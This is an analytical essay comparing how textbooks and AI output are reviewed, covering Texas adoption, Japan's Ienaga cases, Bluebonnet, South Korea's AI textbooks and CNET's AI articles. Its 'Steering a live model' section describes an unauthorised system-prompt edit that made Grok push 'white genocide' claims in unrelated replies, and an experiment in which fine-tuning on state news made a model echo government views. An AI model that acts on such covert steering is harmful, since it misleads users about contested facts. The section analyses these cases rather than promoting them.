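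Much of this pressure came from people who wanted fairer treatment of women and minorities, and the guidelines made the books more inclusive. Religious conservatives pressed publishers from the other side. Stephen Driesler, who ran the school division of the publishers' association, complained that publishers were accused of bias when they portrayed any interest group critically, even if accurately, and of glossing over history when they portrayed it favourably.

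Publishers may give in to political pressure to protect sales, even if they do not share the politics behind it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that approval in one state is worth $20 million in sales, and that a paragraph on global warming raises the risk of rejection by one percentage point. Keeping the paragraph would cost the publisher an average of $200,000 in sales, and hardly any paragraph adds that much. Large states buy enough books to make the incentive strong.

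Texas board member David Bradley welcomed the result. He said in a newspaper interview, cited in the Chiras lawsuit, that publishers were starting to work with conservative groups, which he said better reflected the views of most Texans. Outsiders rarely see the drafts, so it is hard to tell how much publishers cut for this reason.

### Saburo Ienaga's lawsuits in Japan

The Japanese historian Saburo Ienaga spent 32 years in court over cuts to a high school textbook. Japan's government had produced school textbooks until 1948, when it let private publishers write them and had the Ministry of Education screen them. Ienaga filed the first of three suits in 1965. A Tokyo court ruled in 1970 that the screening amounted to censorship, but the Supreme Court overturned the lower courts' decisions in 1982, according to the American Historical Association (1997). The last suit ended in August 1997.

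The ministry's comments on a draft were either "opinions for improvement", which an author could ignore, or "opinions for amendment", which were conditions of approval. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning whether or not a Minister of Education's opinions for improvement* (1997) dealt with both. In 1983 Ienaga had asked to revise 84 passages. The ministry accepted 60 of the changes and attached conditions to the other 24.

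One of those 24 passages described Unit 731, a Japanese army unit that killed prisoners, most of them Chinese, in germ warfare experiments. The ministry ordered Ienaga to delete the whole passage, saying that no reliable scholarly work had appeared and that it was too early to put the subject in a textbook. Ienaga deleted the passage and then sued.

The judges checked that reason against what scholars knew in 1983. By then 36 publications on the unit had appeared, counting reprints, and one of Ienaga's own books had covered it in 1968. The court found no well-known scholarly view that denied the basic facts. It ruled, by three votes to two, that the ministry had misjudged the state of scholarship so badly that its order was illegal.

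The Supreme Court of Japan also gave a general test for such orders. If the ministry calls a passage wrong, judges ask whether scholars widely accept the view behind the objection, and if it calls a passage one-sided, they ask whether scholars still disagree. The test is useful for detecting political capture because it compares the ministry's reason with evidence the ministry does not control.

The test is much weaker when the objection is about emphasis, because a true statement could then fail review for its place in the book. Ienaga had written that Japanese troops in northern China raped women. The ministry did not deny this, but told him to remove it on the grounds that soldiers had done the same in every war. The court said this reason alone would not be enough, but upheld the order because no research showed that such crimes had been especially frequent or cruel in northern China.

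Ienaga had asked for two million yen and received 400,000, about $3,500 according to Graham (1997). According to The Independent, he had contested dozens of changes over three decades and won on four. The judges all agreed that screening itself was constitutional. They reasoned that pupils cannot yet judge what they are taught and need accurate, neutral lessons, and that an author can still sell a rejected textbook as an ordinary book. They added that the state should interfere in the content of education as little as possible.

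Few authors could rely on this remedy. The ruling on Unit 731 came more than thirteen years after the ministry's order. Another textbook author, Nobuyoshi Takashima, also fought for 13 years and won nothing, according to History News Network's *Japan's Top Court Turns Down Professor's Censorship Claim*.

The government has since tied the criteria to its own positions. Asia Business Daily's *The term 'Jonggun Wianbu' in textbooks will be changed by publishers* reports that in 2021 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga told legislators that one of the screening standards is whether events are described in line with the cabinet's unified view, where it has adopted one. The issue was what to call the "comfort women" who were made to serve in Japanese military brothels. The 1997 test is harder to use against a rule like this, because an official can enforce the cabinet's view without making any mistake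 about scholarship.

### The case for state review

Somebody has to choose what public schools teach, and any choice of books favours some views over others. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the Texas board's decisions would reflect its members' opinions and saw nothing wrong with that. Voters elect the board's members and can replace them, but they cannot replace a panel of professors. The board's supporters also argued that members of the public had improved the science books after the official panels did an inadequate job.

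The Gablers' lists showed that people with a political aim can find real mistakes. So did a review by the Texas Public Policy Foundation (2002), one of the think tanks that had opposed Chiras's book. The foundation had sixteen teachers and professors read the social studies books that publishers proposed the following year, and they reported more than 500 factual errors. One book named John Marshall, instead of John Jay, as the first chief justice of the Supreme Court. The foundation also complained about thin coverage, such as a book that called William Jennings Bryan a lawyer and politician without mentioning that he had been secretary of state. It counted these complaints separately from the factual errors, which was more careful than what critics accused the board of doing in 2001.

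Political boards can also reject bad books for good reasons. In 2016 scholars campaigned against the textbook *Mexican American Heritage*. In *Textbooks, Texas, and Discontent*, Garza and Hammack put the number of errors and misleading passages in the book at more than 800. For example, it dated Moses Austin's charter to settle Texas to 1822, the year after he died. Bradley had planned to vote for the book, but The Austin Chronicle reported that the board rejected it unanimously.

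A board loses a lot if it ignores critics because of their motives. It can accept a list of errors from anyone, as long as somebody who knows the subject checks each entry. Elections are a less convincing safeguard. Publishers often sold the Texas edition across the country, and a parent in Ohio could not vote in Texas. Even Texans could not easily judge the board's vote on Chiras's book, because the board gave no formal reasons.

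### Steering a live model

Governments can also influence live AI responses, even though no board approves each reply before a user sees it. A model's developer controls its training data, instructions and filters, and a government can control the developer.

China openly exercises political control over the review of AI models. Most generative models there need approval from the internet regulator before release. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, describes how to assess them. It lists 31 risks that a model's output should avoid. Many are ordinary concerns, such as invasion of privacy or age discrimination. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values" and includes both harming the national image and promoting terrorism.

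The standard sets out three tests of a model's answers:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample checked by hand | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of the 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% are |
| Does the model refuse forbidden questions? | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer permitted questions? | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

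The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. To pass, a model therefore has to give acceptable answers about China and cannot simply refuse to discuss it. At the 90% mark, a model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain a listed risk. The single pass rate combines political offences with ordinary harms, so it does not show which of them a model avoids.

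In practice, companies seem to prepare far more than this. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, the regulator was asking in 2024 for 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, about half of them on political subjects. Officials also tested models themselves. Euronews (2024) reported that one company failed without knowing why and passed after some "guessing". Ienaga knew which sentence to delete, but a developer that has to guess has good reason to block more than the censors want, much as American publishers did with cakes and snowmen.

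Training data can shift a model's politics without any such test. Fortune (2026) described an experiment on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model whose training data included little or no Chinese state media. After researchers trained it further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. The experiment used one fairly small model, but it shows that a developer could give a model a government's views simply by collecting a lot of government-written text for training.

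Changing a model's instructions alters its answers faster than retraining it does. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. A single edit changed what Grok told people around the world, whereas the Texas board needed a majority vote to reject a book.

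Products sold abroad can also reflect the political rules of the country where they were made. In late 2025 NBC News tested Miiloo, a talking toy made in China and sold to American families. When testers asked whether Taiwan was a country, the toy said that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. When they asked why President Xi Jinping looked like Winnie the Pooh, it told them they were being disrespectful. The answers alone do not show whether the toy's maker, the model's developer or the training data was responsible. American parents had no say in these answers, just as parents in Ohio had no say in the books written for Texas.

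### What outsiders can check and contest

Anyone who wants to contest political control needs to know what changed and why, and a printed book at least shows what pupils were given to read. In 2015 a Texas mother, Roni Dean-Burren, posted a photograph of a caption in her son's textbook that presented enslaved Africans as immigrant workers. According to Garza and Hammack, the publisher, McGraw Hill, quickly admitted the mistake, though it had already sold about 140,000 copies. Because the caption was printed in the book, nobody could dismiss it as an unlucky reply, as they could with a screenshot of a live AI response.

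Japan's screening also left a record of the reasons, because examiners let applicants record their spoken explanations or take them down in shorthand. Ienaga could therefore hold the ministry to its claim that no reliable research existed. Florida's forms showed that the state's decisions differed from the reviewers' ratings, but outsiders could not tell why without the public comments and the publishers' revisions. In Texas, people could see how each board member voted on Chiras's book, but the lawsuit ended before anyone had to explain the vote under oath.

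China publishes its criteria and pass marks, which is more than most AI companies do for their own political rules. It also requires companies to tell users about a service's limitations and the data it collects. Those disclosures omit the test questions and the list of at least 10,000 keywords that companies use to screen content. A user who gets a refusal cannot tell which rule caused it, and the developer may not know what the regulator objected to.

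Grok's users noticed the change within a day because the replies were obviously out of place. xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders look for crude instructions of this kind, but not for bias that comes from training. A subtle change would be much harder to catch. If a model slanted 10% of its answers on some subject and an update raised that to 15%, outsiders would need about 700 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to collect the first 700 before the update, when they had no reason to suspect anything.

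## Bluebonnet Learning: 4,200 corrections after approval

Texas had reviewed other publishers' textbooks for decades before it began producing its own. In 2023, House Bill 1605 directed the Texas Education Agency to develop teaching materials for schools across the state, subject to approval by the elected State Board of Education. The agency took public comments on its drafts for three months from May 2024 and released an updated version in October under the name Bluebonnet Learning (Texas Education Agency, 2024). The collection covers mathematics and reading, in English and Spanish.

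The board narrowly approved Bluebonnet that November. *SBOE approves controversial instructional materials*, from the Texas teachers' association ATPE, reports that the deciding vote came from a member whose successor had already won the seat. Districts can choose other materials. According to the Texas Education Agency, they get $40 a pupil for anything the board has approved and another $20 for state-developed material such as Bluebonnet. About one in four districts has said it uses at least part of the reading curriculum, which covers some 400,000 pupils.

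The reading lessons drew national attention for their Bible stories. Several analyses found that the lessons heavily favoured Christianity over other religions, and parents and historians objected that they played down racism and slavery, as The Texas Tribune reported. The agency replied that religious references make up only a fraction of the product. That may be true, but the product also includes all the mathematics lessons, and even a few lessons about religion can favour one faith.

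### An agency that reviews its own work

The Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA) Process* (2026) divides the state's current review process into 58 steps, most of them carried out by the agency or the board. Publishers submit electronic samples, and the agency assembles reviewers into panels. Quality reviewers compare the material with the state curriculum and score it against board-approved criteria. Suitability reviewers, in panels of three, check whether it suits the age group and complies with state law. The agency trains both groups to look for factual errors. The public can comment for 60 days.

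Publishers then see the findings and can correct their material or appeal. The state's education commissioner, who heads the agency, recommends which products to approve, and the board votes. Afterwards the agency checks that publishers have made the changes they promised.

*Chapter 67. State Review and Approval of Instructional Materials* (Texas Education Agency, 2026) requires a full programme in a core subject to cover 100% of the curriculum and contain no factual errors. Factual errors include any mistake that would interfere with learning, such as "significant grammatical or punctuation errors". Publishers also sign affidavits, before they submit anything, that they have checked for errors. The history books of 1992 contained errors despite similar certificates.

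Quality reviewers need three years' relevant experience or strong knowledge of the subject, and the board member for their district must approve them. Suitability reviewers only have to live in Texas. Board members nominate them, and each panel must "reflect the political affiliation" of the board, so the panels are a poor safeguard against political capture by the board.

The rules bar publishers from submitting anything that a current agency employee wrote or contributed to, but they exempt the agency's own materials. The process approved in January 2026 also requires the state's regional education service centres to disclose contracts and partnerships with publishers under review, but it does not require the agency to do so.

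The agency administered the review of its own product, and its commissioner recommended it for approval. Outside reviewers did the scoring and elected board members had the final vote, and there is no evidence that the agency pressured either group. But every mistake found in Bluebonnet meant more work and embarrassment for the agency, which is not the case when it reviews a commercial publisher's book.

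The reviewers found very little wrong. The Texas Education Agency's *IMRA Cycle 2024 Materials Under Consideration and Commissioner Recommendations* (2024) lists a quality score of 511 out of 511 for the first-grade reading lessons. Reviewers found no factual errors in the fourth-grade lessons (Texas Education Agency, 2024) or the fifth-grade lessons (Texas Education Agency, 2024), though members of the public alleged four in the fifth-grade lessons. The agency, as publisher, submitted 45 changes of its own to one of these two grades and 38 to the other.

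By April 2025 the board was approving updates to both grades. That September, staff assured the board that publishers had made all the changes the 2024 review required, according to the Texas State Board of Education's *Report of the State Board of Education Committee of the Full Board* (2025). This kind of check only confirms that publishers corrected errors someone had already listed.

### Counting the changes

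In January 2026 the agency asked the board to approve about 4,200 changes to Bluebonnet, spread over more than 2,100 components. Four other publishers requested 16 changes in total, though the comparison is a little unfair because their products were much smaller. The Texas State Board of Education's *Report of the State Board of Education Committee on Instruction* (2026) names two publishers of algebra courses and two of phonics materials, whereas Bluebonnet's request covered materials from kindergarten reading to Algebra II. Even so, Audrey Young, who chairs that committee, said she had seen long lists of corrections before, but never one with thousands of them.

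The list included typos, wrong page numbers, incorrect answer keys, factual errors and images the agency had no licence to use. Schools had complained about other faults. One administrator could not find a story that the teachers' guide listed and a lesson relied on. Another reported that pages were coming loose and "flying around the classroom", according to The Texas Tribune. Reviewers could not have caught the loose pages because the state's rules forbid publishers to submit a printed copy for review.

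It is less clear how many of the 4,200 changes corrected errors. Agency spokesman Jake Kobersky told The Texas Tribune that some were improvements suggested by teachers, and that the agency had to submit every change separately. Pam Little, the board's vice chair and a former publishing executive, said in FOX 26 Houston's *Texas to spend $8 million to fix errors in controversial Bluebonnet curriculum* that she went through the list again and counted about 1,900 actual errors. The agency attributed about half of the changes to teachers' feedback or grammar, which is roughly consistent with her count, although the state's rules treat a bad enough grammatical mistake as a factual error. Particle.news' *Texas Board Approves Extensive Fixes to State-Written Bluebonnet Curriculum* also attributes the figure of 1,900 to the agency, but as the number of unique changes, many of which were entered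 more than once.

Little's figures for images also differ. In January she cited 547 requests to replace images with licensing problems, and in June she counted 1,062 licensing errors. Neither news report explains the gap. One request may have covered several images, or she may have classified more entries as licensing problems on a second reading. If the total of 1,900 is right, roughly 840 to 1,350 errors were unrelated to licensing.

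More proofreading would not have solved the licensing problem, because an unlicensed photograph looks the same on the page as a licensed one. Somebody has to check every image against a record of permissions, and a clerk is better suited to that than a panel of teachers.

Colin Dempsey, an agency official who helps organise the reviews, said the total was also large because some of the corrections fixed minor errors that recurred across several units. A wrong page reference in a template for 20 units, for example, needs 20 corrections. This makes the number less alarming, but it does not reflect well on the review. A reviewer with only a one in ten chance of noticing the mistake each time it appears would still have an 88% chance of noticing it at least once if they read all 20 units. Either nobody read that much, or people saw such errors and did not report them.

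### Eight weeks to correct a file

The instruction committee backed the agency's request on Thursday, 29 January. The next day the full board postponed its vote. The agency had posted the changes for public review, but board member Will Hickman said he had seen the list only the day before and needed more time. Teachers kept using the existing materials in the meantime.

The next regular meeting was not until April, so the chair, Aaron Kinsey, called a special one for 25 February. Members backed the changes by 8 votes to 6 in committee and then by 9 to 6 in the formal vote that evening, which is why news reports give different results. The Texas State Board of Education's *Minutes* (2026) record that the board gave the agency 30 days to update the digital versions and required the same changes in the next print run.

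The deadline for the digital versions was eight weeks after the postponed vote, although an editor could have made the corrections to an online file in minutes. The full correction time was longer than eight weeks, because teachers had been reporting faults since 2025.

Much of the delay comes from the rules. Any content change to material approved under the current process must be posted on the agency's website for at least 30 days and then approved by a board vote. Correcting a wrong answer in a teacher's key takes the same procedure as rewriting a history lesson. With 30 days' notice and up to 30 more for the update, a correction can take two months even with no wait for a board meeting. The rules are more flexible for books adopted under Texas's older process. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Substitutions and Content Updates*, the agency itself can approve changes to those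 books after seven days, provided that they do not affect coverage of the curriculum.

The stricter rule prevents a publisher from winning approval for one text and then selling schools another. It also prevents the agency from approving small changes to Bluebonnet, its own product. In this case, though, the vote offered little protection. Some members said there were too many changes for the board to vet properly, according to *Feb. 25 State Board of Education Special Meeting Highlights*. At one minute each, 4,200 changes would take 70 hours to read. Texas could instead let publishers fix plain mistakes online immediately and report them to the board afterwards, so that the board votes only on substantive changes. Someone outside the agency would have to decide which changes are substantive.

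### Replacing the books

Printed copies were a bigger problem. In June 2026 it emerged that the agency would spend up to $8.4 million to print and ship corrected materials and dispose of the old ones.

That is about $2,000 for each of the 4,200 changes, or $4,400 for each of the 1,900 errors that Little counted. These averages are a poor guide to what one more error costs, because reprinting a book with one mistake costs about as much as reprinting it with fifty. The total depends mainly on how many copies schools already have. Kobersky put the total at just under $5 per student in the affected schools, which implies about 1.7 million students, more than four times the number covered by the reading curriculum. That number presumably includes schools that use only the mathematics curriculum, and perhaps students who use neither curriculum.

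At $40 an hour, twice the most EdReports pays its reviewers, $8.4 million would have covered 210,000 hours of reading before the books went to press, or 100 hours for each of the 2,100 components. Readers would still have missed some errors, and they could not have spotted the unlicensed images. But a small fraction of that time, plus a check of the image permissions, would probably have saved more than it cost.

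Texas normally makes publishers pay for their own corrections, and it has fined some heavily, as in 1992. Here the state was the publisher, so taxpayers paid, and a fine would only have moved public money between accounts. Dempsey told the board that its rules specify no accountability measures for errors in the state's own materials. The precedent worried Little. If another publisher turned up next year with 3,000 errors, she asked, "what are we going to say?" (FOX 26 Houston, *Texas education board approves more than 4,000 corrections to Bible-infused Bluebonnet curriculum*, 2026).

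The agency has since fired the vendor it held responsible, and its new contracts make vendors pay for their errors. This gives vendors a reason to check their work but doesn't change the agency's role as reviewer.

Board members also had trouble questioning the people who had made Bluebonnet. At the February meeting, some asked to hear from them, but Kinsey said he could not force publishers to testify. Dempsey advised against inviting them because the agency preferred the board to deal with its review staff. Some members said the developers had contacted them privately and offered to answer questions. In June, Little hoped to ask the commissioner, Mike Morath, about the cost. The agency said a late start and scheduling conflicts had left no time. Sentendrey (2026) reported in *Texas Education Agency leader dodges questions about Bluebonnet curriculum mistakes* that an agency leader had declined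 to take questions about the mistakes.

### Since June 2026

The board of Houston's school district, the largest in Texas, voted unanimously on 25 June to adopt Bluebonnet (ABC13 Houston, *HISD board unanimously approves controversial bible-infused Bluebonnet curriculum*, 2026). The state board met that week with more Bluebonnet changes on its agenda, this time to the second-grade reading lessons and the Spanish materials (Texas State Board of Education, *June 2026 Committee on Instruction Item 5*, 2026).

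Other publishers had also made mistakes. The Texas State Board of Education's *June 23, 2026 Committee of the Full Board Item 1* (2026) proposed a deadline of 31 July for publishers that had missed required corrections from the 2025 review or had introduced new errors while making them. Each round of corrections adds to the reviewers' work because the corrected text has to be read again. The agency says it has more reviewers than it had in 2024, but publishers submitted 398 programmes for the 2026 review, on which the board took final action in November.

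In October the agency reported gains in districts that use Bluebonnet, according to KTRH's *TEA Reports Positive Gains For School Districts Using State-Issued Bluebonnet Curriculum* (2026). The gains may well be real, since pupils can learn to read despite errors such as wrong page numbers. But the agency reporting them also wrote the lessons, and the gains don't show how many errors remain.

At least one district found more errors. In August the school board of Montezuma-Cortez, a district of 2,200 pupils in Colorado, voted 4 to 3 to reject Bluebonnet, and its elementary schools stopped using the reading lessons on the third day of term. *Colorado district mirroring Houston ISD reforms backtracks on Bluebonnet* (Ayala, 2026) reports that the objections included errors, the focus on Texas, and the way the district had adopted the lessons over the summer with little notice.

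The board's vice president, Laura DeWitt, whose daughter was in fifth grade, had looked through some of the materials on the first day of school. In a story about a Japanese man who came to Houston in 1904 to plant rice, she found a map that put Houston next to the Florida panhandle. DeWitt called such mistakes "robot errors" and suspected AI. She may be right, but she offered no proof, and people make such mistakes too. A Texas history book misplaced Hawaii in 1992. The agency's deadline for correcting the online files had passed in March, so either the map had survived those corrections too, or the district was using an older copy.

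## South Korea's AI textbooks: a shortened review

Every pupil who opens a Bluebonnet lesson sees the same page, including any faults. In 2024 South Korea reviewed textbooks that adapt to each pupil and approved 76 of them for mathematics, English and computing, according to The Korea Times' *76 AI-based digital textbooks certified for classroom use for first time* (2024). They covered four school years between third grade and the first year of high school. The education ministry planned to make the textbooks compulsory from March 2025 and to add other subjects by 2028. Instead, it made them optional two months before the launch, and in August 2025 parliament removed their status as textbooks.

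### What the software did

A draft decree from the education ministry, 교육부's *교과용도서에 관한 규정 일부개정령안* (2023), defined a digital textbook as one that uses AI and similar technology to give pupils materials and support suited to their ability and level. The AI adapts the lessons, and the definition does not cover who writes them. Some press accounts misdescribed the books, including TMTPOST's *South Korea Approves First AI-Generated Digital Textbooks for Schools* (2024), which called them "created using artificial intelligence".

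The Korea Foundation for the Advancement of Science and Creativity (KOFAC), which reviews mathematics textbooks, expected people to write the AI textbooks. In *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서* (2023), a study of how to review these books, KOFAC left authors and publishers to divide each subject into topics and decide how pupils could move between topics. Textbook authors may have used chatbots to draft exercises, whether for AI textbooks or printed ones.

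In this design, a publisher fixes the explanations and exercises in advance and the software chooses among them. In KOFAC's sample computing lessons, a pupil takes a diagnostic test, studies a concept, takes another test and then reviews the material. KOFAC drew on knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985. The theory treats a subject as a set of topics, some of which depend on others. For example, a pupil who can't find common denominators should practise that before trying to add ½ and ⅓. The American program ALEKS uses the same theory.

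Some of the books also had a feature that generated answers. In a reply to a newspaper column, the ministry referred to "the generative AI of approved AI textbooks", but it did not say how many titles had this feature or what pupils could ask it. So the programme combined vetted material, software that selected from it and, in some titles, live generation.

### Reviewing a book that adapts

The ministry conceded in its draft decree that the existing review could not examine the AI functions. It kept the content review, in which reviewers look for unsuitable material and mistakes, and added a technical review of whether the service is suitable and reliable. KOFAC's criteria also covered how well the software diagnosed pupils and chose material for them. The review fee also needed rethinking, because Korea had charged publishers by the page.

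Suppose a course has 20 steps and the software picks one of three exercises at each. Reviewers can read all 60 exercises in a day or two, but they can't check each of the roughly 3.5 billion routes pupils could take through them. They don't need to check every route for false statements, because each route consists of exercises they have already found to be sound. The danger is that the software picks an exercise that doesn't suit the pupil, leaving the child bored or lost.

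Reviewers can test the software with made-up pupils, such as one who guesses every answer and one who fails only on fractions. Real children's answers are less consistent, and the software needs data on them. When KOFAC surveyed 34 publishers' staff and review experts in August 2023, publishers questioned how effective a review could be with so little early data. They stood to benefit from a lighter review, but their objection is sound because a desk review cannot show that an exercise suits a child who has never tried it.

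A tutor that writes its own answers is even harder to review, because reviewers can only check a sample of what it might write. Japan's education ministry, MEXT, has proposed a stricter rule for digital textbooks. It would allow only functions whose output publishers can reliably explain and reviewers can confirm. An exercise selector with published rules might pass, but an open-ended chatbot probably could not.

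Software also changes after approval. Korea could already cancel a textbook's approval if its content, format or paper quality differed from what reviewers had passed, and the draft decree extended this rule to how a digital service operates. Depending on how strictly officials applied it, a publisher could lose approval for fixing a fault, or could replace the model behind an AI tutor without a new review.

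### Cutting the review to meet the date

The ministry announced the 2025 launch in February 2023, before anyone had written criteria for the books, so KOFAC's study also had to find ways to shorten the review.

One idea was to reduce reviewers' work by letting publishers check their own books and report the results. According to legal advice, reviewers could consult such a report, but they could not force publishers to supply one or use it to skip their own preliminary examination. The ministry's plan let reviewers ask for the reports. The history books that publishers had certified for Texas still contained errors.

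KOFAC also suggested that the same people carry out the content check and the main review, as they already did for resubmitted books. This saves time, but it can remove an independent second reader.

The ministry wanted to drop the inspection of sample copies as well. KOFAC thought this workable because publishers could correct the software after checks in schools, but it warned that the shorter schedule might leave too little time for review. The argument for later correction is partly convincing, since correcting software is much cheaper than reprinting a book, but it means that pupils encounter the errors before they are fixed.

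In January 2025 the lawmaker Kang Kyung-sook asked the education minister why the programme had been so rushed. Rest of World reported the timetable she cited:

| Stage | Printed textbooks | AI textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 18 months | 12 months |
| Review | 9 months | 3 months |
| Preparation | 6 months | 3 months |
| Total | 33 months | 18 months |

The official dates roughly match the figures from Kang, who opposed the programme. KOFAC's schedule listed the review announcement for September 2023. Publishers submitted their books between 19 and 21 August 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *146 AI Textbooks Submitted for Review... Final Selection in November*. The ministry published the approved list 100 days later, on 29 November, and term began in March.

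Review time was cut the most, by two-thirds. If review had taken nine months and preparation six, the books submitted in August 2024 would have been ready in November 2025, in time for the school year that began in March 2026. The ministry could have kept both stages at full length by delaying the launch one year.

The reviewers rejected 70 of the 146 titles that publishers submitted, nearly half. The number of applicants fell from 21 to 12, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbooks Unveiled... On-Site Implementation Procedures Underway*. But a high rejection rate does not show how many errors remained in the titles that passed. The reviewers also had to assess about ten titles a week, more than the roughly six a week that strained California's volunteers in 1999.

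Four people from the software company Elice worked with KOFAC's study team, and the company built the team's sample computing lessons. Elice later announced that it had won approval for its own computing textbooks. There is no evidence that the earlier work helped it win approval, but reviewers of a new kind of product may find few experts who don't also sell it.

### The reported Dokdo error

On 18 November 2024, shortly before the final list came out, the chemist Lee Deok-hwan criticised some approved books in *AI Textbooks Captured by Internet Garbage Information*, an opinion column in The Asia Business Daily. He said they described Dokdo as a "territorial dispute area". South Korea controls these islets and rejects Japan's claim to them, so the phrase would break the ministry's rules for textbooks. Lee also objected to descriptions of two episodes of political violence in the 1940s. He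 dismissed as an excuse the explanation that such answers appeared only on teachers' screens.

The newspaper published a rebuttal from the ministry after mediation by South Korea's Press Arbitration Commission. The ministry said the approved books contained no incorrect answers "viewed by students" on these subjects, and that their generative AI was unlikely to make things up.

The two accounts can both be true, because the ministry's denial covers what pupils saw and Lee's complaint may concern a tool for teachers. A mathematics or computing book is unlikely to discuss Dokdo in its fixed text, so a generated answer seems the likelier source, but neither side published the exchange. If a teacher's tool did produce the answer, the reviewers faced the question of whether approval of a textbook covers everything its software might generate for the teacher, which had never come up with printed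 books.

### Why schools gave the books up

Pupils began using the books in March 2025. Teachers, parents and pupils complained of factual errors, technical faults, extra work, privacy risks and more screen time. Ko Ho-dam, a high school pupil on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that technical problems had delayed all the classes and that the lessons did not suit Ko's level. Kim Cha-myung, a primary school teacher near Seoul, found that the books saved time and helped struggling pupils.

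A longer content review would probably have caught more of the factual errors, but it is impossible to say how many because the complaints didn't include a count. Lee Hyun-joon, a mathematics teacher in Pyeongtaek, thought the books were poor and hastily put together. This suggests that the shorter development time was as much to blame as the review, since reviewers can reject a rushed book but can't do much to improve it.

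The lessons were poorly matched to pupils, so a classroom trial was needed. Lee Bohm, a former adviser to Seoul's education office, said schools should have tried the AI in homework or practice first. Doing so would also have given publishers the data they lacked in 2023.

Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* (2025) described broken devices, connections too slow for the software and classes that went back to print mid-term. A longer review of the textbooks would not have fixed the schools' equipment. Teachers also had little preparation, with Lee Deok-hwan putting their training at six hours. For these problems, the three months cut from preparation may have mattered more than the six months cut from review.

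Privacy was partly a matter for the technical review. On 5 December 2024, six days after the ministry published the approved list, the Telecommunications Technology Association was still signing up developers for help with finding security weaknesses and meeting the required cloud security standard. This does not show that any approved book was unsafe, and the publishers said they had followed the country's security rules and stored no personal data. No review could have resolved concerns about screen time, because the textbooks were digital.

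The share of schools using the books fell from 37% in the first semester to 19% (2,095 schools) in the semester that began in September, according to data that Kang compiled. Parliament had changed the law in between, and schools lost the funding that came with textbook status, so the drop is not simply a judgment on the books' quality. A computing teacher told Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, that using the books without that funding was "almost impossible". The 63% of schools that did not use the books in the first semester had decided without trying them in their own classrooms.

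### The change of government

The National Assembly voted on 4 August 2025 to limit textbooks to printed books and e-books. It had passed an earlier version of the bill in December 2024, three months before the AI textbooks launched, but the acting president vetoed it. Errors in class therefore could not have influenced most lawmakers' initial opposition to the AI books' textbook status.

President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had championed the programme, lost office in April 2025 after trying to impose martial law. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, had promised while campaigning to reverse the policy. A better review would probably not have prevented the reversal, but it would have deprived opponents of one of their best arguments.

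The government had spent more than 1.2 trillion won ($850 million), including equipment and teacher training, and publishers had invested about 800 billion won ($567 million). Some of the public money bought devices that schools can use for other things. The publishers had developed the textbooks expecting schools to be required to use them, but the requirement never took effect. Several publishers sued the ministry in April 2025, and their association planned a constitutional complaint and a claim for damages. A year's delay for a full review would also have cost the publishers money, but far less than losing the compulsory market.

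Breeze in Busan pointed out that schools could still buy the software as supplementary material under the new law, but without government review. The ministry said it would suspend the reviews already under way. Parliament had responded to a rushed review by leaving later versions of the software with no official review.

By August 2026 the education ministry had announced a more conventional project, in which teachers would write textbooks for 16 school subjects related to AI, six of them for primary schools. It also held a workshop to train these teachers. Pupils are due to start using the books in March 2028, about 18 months after the workshop. The AI textbooks had the same amount of time for development, review and preparation combined.

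## People checking AI drafts: CNET's articles and doctors' replies

The American technology site CNET began publishing AI-drafted articles on personal finance in late 2022. Its editors had a simpler job than South Korea's reviewers, who had too little time to check a complicated product. Each article was a short explainer on a familiar question, such as how to close a bank account, and an editor worked on every one before it appeared.

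### CNET's 77 articles

CNET published 77 AI-drafted articles from November 2022, about 1% of its output over the period. Editors outlined each article, had the company's AI tool write a draft, then expanded and edited it, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. Editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo said an editor with expertise in the topic would review, fact-check and edit every article before publication, the trade magazine B&T reported.

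In January 2023 the news site Futurism revealed that CNET was publishing articles drafted by AI, and then told CNET about errors in one called "What Is Compound Interest?" CNET corrected five mistakes in it. The article had said that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest, compounding annually, would earn $10,300 in a year. It would earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. An editor who checked the multiplication would have found it correct. To spot the mistake, the editor had to notice that "earn" implied the savings would roughly double in a year at 3%.

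The article made the same mistake in a second example, where the right answer was $304.53. It also claimed that one-year certificates of deposit compound only annually and gave the wrong monthly payment on a car loan. It confused APR, a measure of interest that leaves out compounding, with APY, which includes it. Motherboard reported that CNET posted the correction less than an hour after Guglielmo published a defence of the experiment.

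CNET then audited the whole series and corrected 41 of the 77 articles, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Guglielmo said only a small number needed substantial changes. Others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording, and some had phrases too close to other publications' articles. CNET had a plagiarism checker, but said either the editor had not used it properly or it had missed the copying. CNET paused the project. Its owner, Red Ventures, later replaced the checker and planned changes to its editorial checkpoints before a restart, Futurism reported.

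At least 53% of the articles had a fault that editing had missed. Calculating the editors' detection rate requires counting the errors they removed from the drafts as well. The figure also doesn't show how CNET's human writers would have done in the same audit.

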